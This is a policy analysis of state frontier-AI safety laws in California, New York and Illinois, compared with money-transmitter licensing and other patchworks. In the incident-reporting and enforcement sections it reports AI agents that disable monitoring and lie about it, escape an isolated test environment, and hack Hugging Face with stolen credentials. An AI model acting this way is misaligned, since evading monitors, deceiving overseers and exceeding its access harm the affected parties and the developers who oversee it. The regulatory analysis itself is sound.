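# What earlier state regulatory patchworks predict about fragmented AI safety law

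## How states and Congress divide the power to regulate

A regulatory patchwork is a set of state laws on the same activity that differ in scope, duties or enforcement. Patchworks are common in the United States because state legislatures can regulate business without waiting for Congress. One is now forming around the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. California's took effect in January 2026, along with several other state AI laws (Schmidt, *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*). Congress had still not set a federal rule by June, when *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were continuing to regulate AI six months after the president had warned them not to.

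State AI safety law is too new to have much of a record, but other state patchworks are decades old. States license money transmitters, supervise insurers, and in many cases permit cannabis sales, and each field provides evidence of what happened when state rules diverged. How far that evidence applies to a few AI developers, each selling one product nationwide, depends partly on the law that allows states to regulate.

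### State power and federal override

A state can pass a safety law without a special grant of authority because it already holds the police power, the general power to govern, which includes regulating for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general power, so Congress has to rely on a power listed in the Constitution. For business regulation, that is usually the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". Selling an AI model in all fifty states is plainly such commerce, so both levels of government can regulate the model's developer. If their rules conflict, the federal rule prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause.

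Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides it into express and implied forms. Express preemption is easier to spot because the federal statute contains a clause barring state law. In 1978, for example, Congress barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services" (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

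Implied preemption needs no such clause. Under field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot regulate the field even with laws that agree with the federal ones. When the Supreme Court applied this to grain warehouses in 1947, state claims failed even where the federal standard was weaker. Nuclear safety is another such field, but the Court has allowed some state laws that affect it. In 1983 it upheld a California statute that blocked new nuclear plants until a state agency found adequate means of disposing of spent fuel. The Court reasoned that California's motive was economic, so the statute fell outside the safety field. In 1990 it let a whistleblower at a nuclear laboratory sue for retaliation under state law, because the effect on the laboratory's safety decisions was not "direct and substantial". State proposals on frontier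 AI have also included whistleblower protections, so a federal AI safety law would raise a similar question about which state laws fall within the federal field.

Conflict preemption is narrower, applying where a firm cannot obey both state and federal law, or where the state law stands in the way of a federal goal. Adkins and colleagues report that the Court has found compliance with both laws impossible even where a company could have avoided the conflict by not selling its product.

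In all these cases, judges try to determine what Congress intended. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause, and lower courts have disagreed about this since. A state would be unwise to rely on the presumption to protect its AI law.

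A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. One statute can do both. Federal pesticide law lets states regulate the sale and use of a pesticide, so long as they do not permit what federal law prohibits, but it forbids them from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Congress usually preserves this kind of state authority through a savings clause, a provision that shields certain state laws from preemption. Duke University (2022), in a one-page guide, cautions that the effect of such a clause depends greatly on its exact wording.

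The anti-commandeering rule also limits Congress, which may regulate private actors but may not issue orders to state governments. For AI, Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, this means Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private parties in it. The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate struck from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1, included no substitute oversight. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that this was one reason the moratorium strained the constitutional limits of preemption. A House draft of June 2026 instead paired a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" with federal duties for large developers, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The federal scheme need not be extensive,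 though. When Congress barred state airline rules in 1978, it was also cutting back its own regulation.

### When Congress has passed nothing

No comprehensive federal AI law exists, so a state safety law has little to conflict with. An executive order can direct lawsuits, but it cannot preempt state law by itself. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, points out that preemption has to rest on something Congress enacted.

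Opponents of a state law can also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause. The Supreme Court has long read the Commerce Clause as a restraint on states as well as a power for Congress, so a state may not unduly restrict interstate trade even where Congress has been silent, or "dormant". In January 2026 the Department of Justice set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on this ground among others. The department has not always used the argument. When it joined a suit against Colorado's AI law in April, it did not mention effects on other states in its complaint, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

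The doctrine's central rule is a ban on protectionism. The Court struck down a New York law that stopped out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk below the minimum price the state guaranteed to its own farmers. The test for laws that treat everyone alike comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a challenge to Arizona's requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state also be packed there. Under *Pike*, such a law survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Some older opinions also seemed to forbid any state law that in practice controlled business done elsewhere, an idea known as extraterritoriality.

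Pork producers tried and failed to turn that last idea into a firm rule. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in, wherever the farm is. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's statement of the question in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2022), which gives the producers' side, Californians eat 13 percent of the nation's pork but raise hardly any pigs, so farmers in other states would bear nearly all the cost of compliance. The producers argued that an "almost per se" rule forbade this. All nine Justices rejected that rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The majority observed that virtually every state law has effects beyond the state's border, and said judges should use "extreme caution" before striking one down when Congress has not legislated on the matter.

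On the *Pike* test the Justices split in an odd way.

| Justices | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh that burden against the law's benefits? | Outcome favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

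Five Justices saw a substantial burden and six thought courts could do the weighing that the balancing test requires, but only four held both views, so the producers lost. The test remained law, though no Justice applied it in this case.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine this leaves in place. Denning's article *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concludes that the extraterritoriality rule is gone but the rest of the doctrine survives. A post on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation likewise argues that courts can still strike down some laws that do not discriminate. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) calls the *Pike* test still viable, but expects that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens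 against its benefits. Kalen (2026), in *Pork Producers, Product Bans, and Petering Out Formant Commerce Clause Extraterritoriality Inquiries*, argues that courts should drop this balancing altogether and look only for intentional discrimination. On any of these readings, a state AI law that treats local and outside developers alike is hard to challenge merely because it is expensive for out-of-state companies.

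The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI differs enough from pork that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional even after *Ross*, because AI development involves interstate commerce far more than older technologies did. The Harvard Law Review essay disagrees. Courts were once suspicious of state internet laws because website operators could not tell where their readers were, so obeying New York's law meant changing the site for everybody. Services can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law while acknowledging how much the internet had changed. That was a free-speech case, so it applies to the Commerce Clause only by analogy.

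The point about location applies well to rules on what a chatbot may show a user in Texas, but much less to a firm-wide rule, a state requirement that binds a company's whole business wherever it operates. A developer that has trained only one model cannot have one procedure for assessing catastrophic risk in New York and another in Ohio. In *Ross*, four Justices noted that a pork producer could change all its farms, keep a separate supply for California, or leave the California market. A developer under a firm-wide rule has practically no equivalent to keeping a separate supply.

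Even so, a developer can usually satisfy two demanding states by meeting the stricter standard or filing two reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justices left unanswered the harder question of what happens when two states' requirements contradict each other.

### Which level should make the rules

If courts will mostly leave state laws standing, Congress must choose between fifty state rules and one national rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins approach that choice with a principle from economics, which holds that each issue should go to the most local level of government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policies.

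The case for local rules is strongest where markets vary from place to place and local regulators know them best. People in different states may also want different rules, and letting each state choose is worthwhile if consumers gain more from rules that suit them than firms lose from the lack of uniformity. Variation also helps when nobody is sure what works, because states can try different rules, watch the results and adjust.

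Central rules do better where there are large economies of scale, as in commercial aviation or drug development, because a company that must satisfy many regimes loses some of the advantage of its size. Network effects also favor central rules. A payment or telephone system is worth more to each user the more people it reaches, so fragmentation makes it worse for everyone. Building expertise once can also take fewer resources than building it in fifty states. And a state legislature has little reason to consider, and often no way to measure, the burdens its rule places on the rest of the country. The pork case is an extreme example because the voters were in one state and the farms were in others.

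By these tests, developing large AI models looks like a national industry. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the high up-front cost of research and data centers, the low cost of serving one more customer, and the range of products a company can build on a single model. They see a stronger case for uniform rules for model development than for most uses of AI, such as screening mortgage applications, where states have local knowledge.

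Two complications usually get too little weight. The first is that one state's safety rules also benefit people in other states. If a rule in New York stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, people in every other state are safer, and New York gets only a fraction of the benefit. A state acting for its own residents might therefore regulate too little as easily as too much. The second is that uniform regulation can still be strict, and a single regulator's mistakes apply nationwide. The federal regulators of nuclear power and of drugs both promote uniformity in national markets, and critics accuse both of slowing innovation well beyond what safety justifies.

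Fu and Phillips-Robins treat the division of authority as a spectrum. A state may legislate in a fully national market because Congress is deadlocked, to show that an approach can work, or to gain leverage in negotiations over the federal law it expects.

### Three origins of a patchwork

The older patchworks arose in different ways, which affects what we can learn from each. Congress left the licensing of money transmitters, which move funds for customers, mostly to the states, so a company that wants to operate nationally deals with each state separately. The dormant Commerce Clause applies to those state licensing laws in the ordinary way.

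States regulate insurance because Congress assigned it to them by statute. That makes state insurance law less vulnerable to legal challenge, since the dormant Commerce Clause restrains states only where Congress has not authorized their actions. But Congress can also take the authority back, and insurance regulators have had to work knowing this.

Congress bans cannabis, but many states permit it. A state license does not lift the federal ban, but the anti-commandeering rule stops Congress from ordering states to enact their own bans, so both sets of laws remain in force. Legal sales stay within each state's borders, which creates separate state markets where there might have been a single national one.

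Frontier AI safety law has so far developed as money transmission law did, with states regulating areas that Congress left open. A federal statute could change that quickly, and the history of insurance regulation might then be the better guide.

The same three questions apply to each of these histories. First, how much did differing state rules add in fees, staff and delay, and did they keep services out of some states? Second, did firms exploit the differences by arranging a business, product or location so that a more lenient rule applied? Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, and where it is easy, the most lenient state can end up setting the standard for customers in other states. Third, if the federal government acted, was it because of the cost to industry, harm to the public, one state that went much further than the others, or a crisis that had little to do with the patchwork?

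## The frontier AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws on frontier AI are largely alike, because lawmakers in New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, often word for word. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both take effect on January 1, 2027.

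No national body drafted a shared text for the three laws. California's SB 53 was a milder successor to a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's legislature passed a quite different bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment enacting those changes, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and brought New York largely into line with California. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, which the Daily Herald described as furthering a push for a "state-driven national framework" in place of federal rules.

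Illinois was the third state to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a common template, and no other state appears to have done so by December 2026. Virginia legislators considered licensing independent organizations to verify AI safety but instead asked a state commission to study the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

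### What the laws require

All three laws apply to developers of frontier models and set the computing threshold at 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

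| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (one agency) |
| Published safety framework | Large developers, with yearly review | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
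| Transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, to the agency and the attorney general |
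| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large developers, every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Ownership filing and fee | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

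The published framework matters most. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. But the states leave the substance of the framework to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or misleads people about it. An awkward side effect is that companies that promise more have more ways to break the law.

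The Illinois audit partly fixes this. Each year, a large developer must hire an outside party, with no financial ties between them, to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep the public safe.

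The main gap in New York's law is its lack of whistleblower protection. California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Earlier versions of New York's bill included whistleblower protection and audits, but the final deal dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

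New York and Illinois, unlike California, prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a current statement of its ownership and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for missing or false filings is $1,000 a day. This requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to a license, though neither statute gives the regulator grounds to refuse a complete filing. New York's regulator will be part of the department that already supervises insurers and licenses money transmitters.

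### Differences, duplicates and conflicts

Nothing in the three statutes forces a developer to break one law in order to obey another. That would happen if, for example, Illinois made a developer publish something that New York required it to keep secret. Each statute also lets a developer redact published documents to comply with other law, which prevents one obvious kind of conflict.

A developer can resolve most of the differences by following the strictest rule everywhere. A framework detailed enough for New York will also satisfy California and Illinois, and all three states accept machine-readable risk summaries. A whistleblower channel that satisfies California needs only small changes for Illinois, where employees may also report concerns to the state's emergency agency. Sending every state's incident reports within 72 hours easily meets California's deadline. Before New York amended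 its law, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* predicted that companies might design their incident procedures around New York's deadline.

Filings, fees and penalties add up across states. A statement filed in Illinois doesn't satisfy New York's filing requirement, and the developer has to pay toward both regulators. All three states can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company with one framework for the whole country could break three laws with a single lapse. It would then owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total. California's attorney general can also enforce any extra detail the company adds to that framework to satisfy New York.

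A company selling one model nationwide should expect to be subject to all three laws wherever it is based. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that it may therefore reach developers outside California.

In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Caleb Knapp (2026) of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that the states are more likely to set a de facto national standard than to create a 50-state patchwork. The Alliance is an advocacy group that lobbies for state AI safety laws and has since joined a lawsuit against five developers, so he is not neutral. But judging by the text of these three laws, he is right so far.

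That could change. New York's office can write its own rules without a new statute, and may consider further reporting requirements, such as requiring information about what happened after an incident. California's Department of Technology will recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If the legislature updates them on the department's advice and the other two states do not follow, the laws will start to cover different companies.

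The states also differ in how they would defer to a federal standard. All three let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. In California and New York, this covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept federal compliance for the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Equivalence could be hard to reach even on reporting. The House draft of June 2026 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, as California does. A 15-day deadline is hard to call "substantially equivalent" to a 72-hour one.

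### When a developer has to report an incident

An example makes the deadlines easier to compare. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a frontier developer find logs showing that a model working inside the company switched off a monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. This scenario is plausible, since California's attorney general has noted that OpenAI reported in the fall of 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

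The engineers have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but they don't confirm it until Thursday, March 11.

In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from the reasonable belief, so reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, a week before the engineers are sure. California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a term SB 53 does not define. The report is due on March 16 if the developer discovered the incident on March 1, or on March 26 if discovery means confirmation. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) takes the second reading, that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, the New York and Illinois reports would be due 22 days before California's.

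Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline but accepted the New York legislators' shorter one in the final negotiations, Route Fifty reports. The legislators also wanted developers to report imminent threats, but did not get that requirement.

If the engineers realize that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This notice is separate from the report to the state's AI regulator, so a careful developer would make both. The reports need little work. Every state requires the date, a short plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, and a developer can send an amended version later. The developer could satisfy all four offices by sending them the same text by March 4.

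Whether the developer has to report at all is harder, because it depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. For reporting purposes the three states use the same one. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
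- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The model in the example could fall into the last category, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and it has an interest in finding no material increase.

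If thieves copy the weights of the company's best model and nobody is hurt, none of the three states requires a report. New York's original text probably would have. JD Supra described that version as covering events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and the National Law Review listed theft of model weights, failures of technical controls and unauthorized use among them. When New York adopted California's definition in 2026, it simplified the patchwork but also stopped requiring reports of some serious near misses.

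The whistleblower part of California's SB 53 has a second, slightly wider definition, under which theft of model weights also counts if it leads only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, because the law covers those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not add to what the company must report. The House draft would change the result again because it does not require actual harm but leaves out deception. It might well cover the stolen weights but not the disabled monitor.

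These definitions have already mattered in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Public accounts describe stolen credentials and a breach of Hugging Face's servers, but mention no deaths or injuries. California's SB 53 was the only frontier law in force, and it does not require a report for a loss of control without physical harm. The deception category might have applied, but OpenAI could have contested that, so it is unclear whether the law required a report of the incident.

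The public would not know if OpenAI had filed an incident report, because all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. California is due to begin publishing anonymized summaries of the reports in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

### What compliance costs

There appears to be no sound estimate of what these three laws cost developers. The companies that complain about state regulation have an interest in a high estimate, and their arguments have tended to be general. In an August 2025 letter to California, for instance, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if regulations had encumbered the state's aerospace industry. OpenAI also argued that California is most effective when it creates "a national model for states to follow", and the state's law has roughly become one.

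Major developers already do much of the work that these statutes require. The California Legislature found that they published safety frameworks voluntarily as standard practice. A developer can also include its transparency report in the longer document, often called a system card or model card, that it publishes with a new model. The extra cost of these documents is mostly lawyers' time, plus whatever it costs to be legally bound by a document that used to be voluntary.

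The Illinois audit is probably the largest new expense, but nobody has had to buy one yet, so its price is unknown. The fees are also unknown. New York and Illinois will divide their regulators' costs among the few large developers. If, hypothetically, an office cost $5 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that would have to pay. The bigger costs, if there are any, would come from delayed releases or from changes in how a company tests its models, and those are much harder to measure.

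There is also little practice to study, because only California's law is in force and no developer has yet had to comply with all three. Since the texts are similar, the obvious approach is for a developer to use one framework nationwide, and the first test of that approach comes in January 2027. Illinois will not require a framework until 2028, by which time its large developers will already need one for California and New York.

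### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. It alleged that OpenAI had done so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, Fortune (2026) reported. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, follow it and be honest about it. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune also reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

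On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, using laws older and broader than SB 53. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 appears neither there nor in the opening allegations. It could still play a part in the case, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can prove a violation of that law by showing that the defendant broke another statute.

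Bonta's allegations would fit SB 53 fairly well. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards, and SB 53 prohibits close versions of both. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. Bonta also writes that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents as a loss of control unless someone was hurt.

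The available remedies may explain the choice of law. When a developer breaches its safety duties, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, Boone reports. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

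*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of the full set of incidents. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. If they are true, the state was still trying to get basic facts about loss of control months after the attack, even though it already had a frontier reporting law.

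Others have sued under general law. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed a case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rests on the same unfair competition law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53's safety duties, so this law gave the groups another way to sue. They want to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Florida, which has no frontier law, had sued OpenAI in June under its deceptive practices act and common law. That case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

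These suits could fragment AI regulation more than the three frontier laws do. If a California judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests models, the order will in practice apply across the company, and a judge in another state could order something different. Although the legislatures coordinated their frontier laws, all three statutes preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so they do not block these suits. The June House draft would not block them either, because its bar on state laws does not extend to laws of general applicability, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. California's unfair competition and nuisance laws are both generally applicable.

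## Money transmitters: a national business licensed state by state

A money transmitter is a non-bank business, such as Western Union, MoneyGram or PayPal, that takes money from one customer and delivers it to someone else. State regulators define the business broadly, as moving money "from Point A to Point B", and treat a phone app the same as a shop counter, according to *Overseeing the Fintech Revolution* by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). CSBS, the association of state financial regulators, has the best data on the licensing system and a strong interest in defending it.

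The business crossed state lines from the start. Western Union began wiring money over its telegraph network in 1871, with railroad station masters as its agents, according to CSBS's *Reengineering Nonbank Supervision* (2019). In the early 1900s, steamship agents sent immigrants' savings home to Europe and Asia. Several states treated this as illegal banking, but New Jersey allowed it with a yearly $10 certificate. Today's licenses apply much the same idea on a larger scale. State-licensed transmitters handled $5.5 trillion in payments in 2023, according to CSBS's *The Reality of Money Transmission*.

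No federal agency checks whether money transmitters can pay what they owe. The Treasury Department enforces rules against money laundering, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rules on money sent abroad, but the states handle the rest of the regulation, including that check.

### What a license requires

Every state except Montana licenses money transmitters. A company needs a license in each of these states where it has customers, even if it has no office there, so a company with customers in every state needs 49 state licenses.

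*Telegraphs, Steamships, and Virtual Currency* (Scott 2020), a report for Congress, describes the usual requirements for a state license. A company must provide details of its owners and officers, have a minimum net worth, and buy a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay customers up to a set amount if the company cannot. It must also hold "permissible investments", which are safe assets such as bank deposits and Treasury securities, to cover the money it owes customers. State examiners inspect its finances and management, usually once a year.

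The permissible investments do most to protect customers. A transmitter with $1 million of customers' money must hold $1 million in permissible investments, so in principle it could pay all its customers on the same day. A bank could not, because it lends out much of the money its customers deposit. The transmitter's net worth absorbs business losses before they reach that reserve, and the bond is a backup if the reserve falls short.

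States broadly agreed on this design but set very different amounts. Scott reports that Alabama's minimum net worth was $5,000, while Arizona's was $100,000 plus $50,000 for other locations. In *Fatal Fragments* (Yale Journal of Law and Technology, 2016), Lo compared the five most populous states and found minimum bonds ranging from $50,000 in Florida to $500,000 in New York. Florida made up for its small bond by requiring audited accounts and an anti-money-laundering compliance officer, neither of which New York required. A company with thousands of customers in Florida and a handful in New York still had to post a bond ten times as large in New York.

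### A federal crime built on state law

Congress has never replaced these licenses with a federal one. Instead, in 1992 it made it a federal crime to operate without a required state license. The offense, section 1960 of the federal criminal code, carries up to five years in prison.

Lawmakers were worried about drug money. According to *One-hour Money Laundering* (2008), a law journal article on section 1960, banks were getting better at reporting suspicious cash, so launderers turned to storefront transmitters, many of them unlicensed. Congress modeled section 1960 on an existing federal ban on gambling businesses that break state law. In 1994 it also required transmitters to register with the Treasury, but the US Code's *Registration of money transmitting businesses* leaves state requirements in force. The same law asked the states to develop a model statute and adopt uniform rules, according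 to the summary *ML Suppression 1994*.

Prosecutors rarely used section 1960 at first, and only one published case dealt with it before 2001. Congress then made convictions easier by dropping a requirement that the defendant intentionally operated without a license. The current text, in the US Code's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (2022), applies "whether or not the defendant knew" that the state required a license, provided that the state makes unlicensed operation a crime.

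Federal law makes ambiguity in a state's definition of money transmission riskier for companies. *The Need for a Federal Alternative to State Money Transmission Licensing* (Van Valkenburgh, 2018) gives the example of a payments company that might conclude it is a money transmitter in Iowa but not in Alabama. If it is wrong about Alabama, it may have committed a federal felony. Congress intervened because of money laundering, and it made the penalty for missing a license much more severe without addressing the cost of getting 49 of them.

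### What national coverage costs

Nobody appears to have properly measured the full cost of national coverage. Payment and lending companies, which want the cost reduced, told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that their state licenses may cost $1 million to $30 million, according to GAO's *Is the Regulatory Environment Stifling Financial Innovation* (2018). A payments executive told the trade magazine Digital Transactions that her company had spent just over $10 million on its first 41 licenses, or about $244,000 each, over five years.

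Lo's figures are far lower, at nearly $180,000 to get licensed nationwide and about $140,000 a year after that. They come from sources published in 2013 and 2014 and cover only the applications and the cost of financing the bonds, not lawyers, auditors or anti-money-laundering programs. The gap between these estimates suggests that professional help and staff time make up most of the cost.

Some of that work is repetition. A Washington State regulator conceded in PYMNTS's *Cryptos And Sandboxes And Streamlined Money Licensing (Oh My!)* that companies may have to submit the same information to several states. Payment companies told GAO that they often undergo multiple state examinations a year. Van Valkenburgh says the companies typically pay the examiners' travel and hotel bills.

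These costs are largely fixed, so they matter most to small companies. In 2014, start-ups raised just over $1 million on average in their first round of outside funding, and Lo calculates that even the low cost estimate could use up a third of that. An established company can spread the same expense over millions of customers, and the expense protects it from competitors that cannot afford it.

Most licensed companies do not operate nationwide. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Report* lists 218 companies as money services firms, and in 2017 they did business in an average of eight states. Some presumably didn't want to expand, so the average doesn't show how many the licensing system held back.

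### Start-ups and the ways around a license

Lo argues that fragmented licensing can force a payments start-up to close early. His main example is FaceCash, a California app that let shoppers pay by displaying a barcode while the cashier checked their photograph. After California extended its licensing law to domestic transfers in 2010, the company behind FaceCash wanted to apply for a license, but it said the regulator would not tell it how much money it needed to qualify. Applying anyway was risky, because every other state would ask whether a regulator had ever denied the company a license. FaceCash closed soon afterward.

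Other companies operated first and got licensed later. PayPal refused to get licenses until a group of states pressured it. Square, which processes card payments for small merchants, started in 2009 without all the licenses it needed. Illinois ordered it to stop in 2013 and Florida fined it $507,000, but by then Square could afford to pay. Two years later, Illinois decided that companies like Square did not need a license.

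Lo's title, *Fatal Fragments*, overstates his evidence. Illinois sent orders to five companies in January 2013, and he found only one that seemed to have gone out of business. He acknowledges that few closures have resulted directly from licensing. Any larger loss would be companies that were never started, which he can only infer from cases like FaceCash.

Lo's case against duplicate licensing is stronger. He accepts that companies like PayPal, whose main business is holding and moving money, need regulation. He sees much less reason to license a marketplace such as Airbnb, which handles payments only as part of another service. For both kinds of company, he argues, each additional state license adds only a little protection for customers. He wants the states to adopt the same exemptions, share more of their paperwork and give promising start-ups temporary waivers. He does not want Congress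 to preempt state law.

Companies have found several legal ways to avoid licensing:

- They can pay someone else to handle the money. TaskRabbit, which matches workers with small jobs, used the payment processor Braintree so that it never controlled customers' funds.
- They can become an "agent of the payee". If a customer's debt is settled the moment the agent receives the money, the customer loses nothing if the agent then fails. New York and California exempted such agents by statute when Lo wrote, while Illinois and Florida apparently did not.
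- They can become the "authorized delegate" of a licensed company, which then answers for their conduct. Lo compares this to renting a license.
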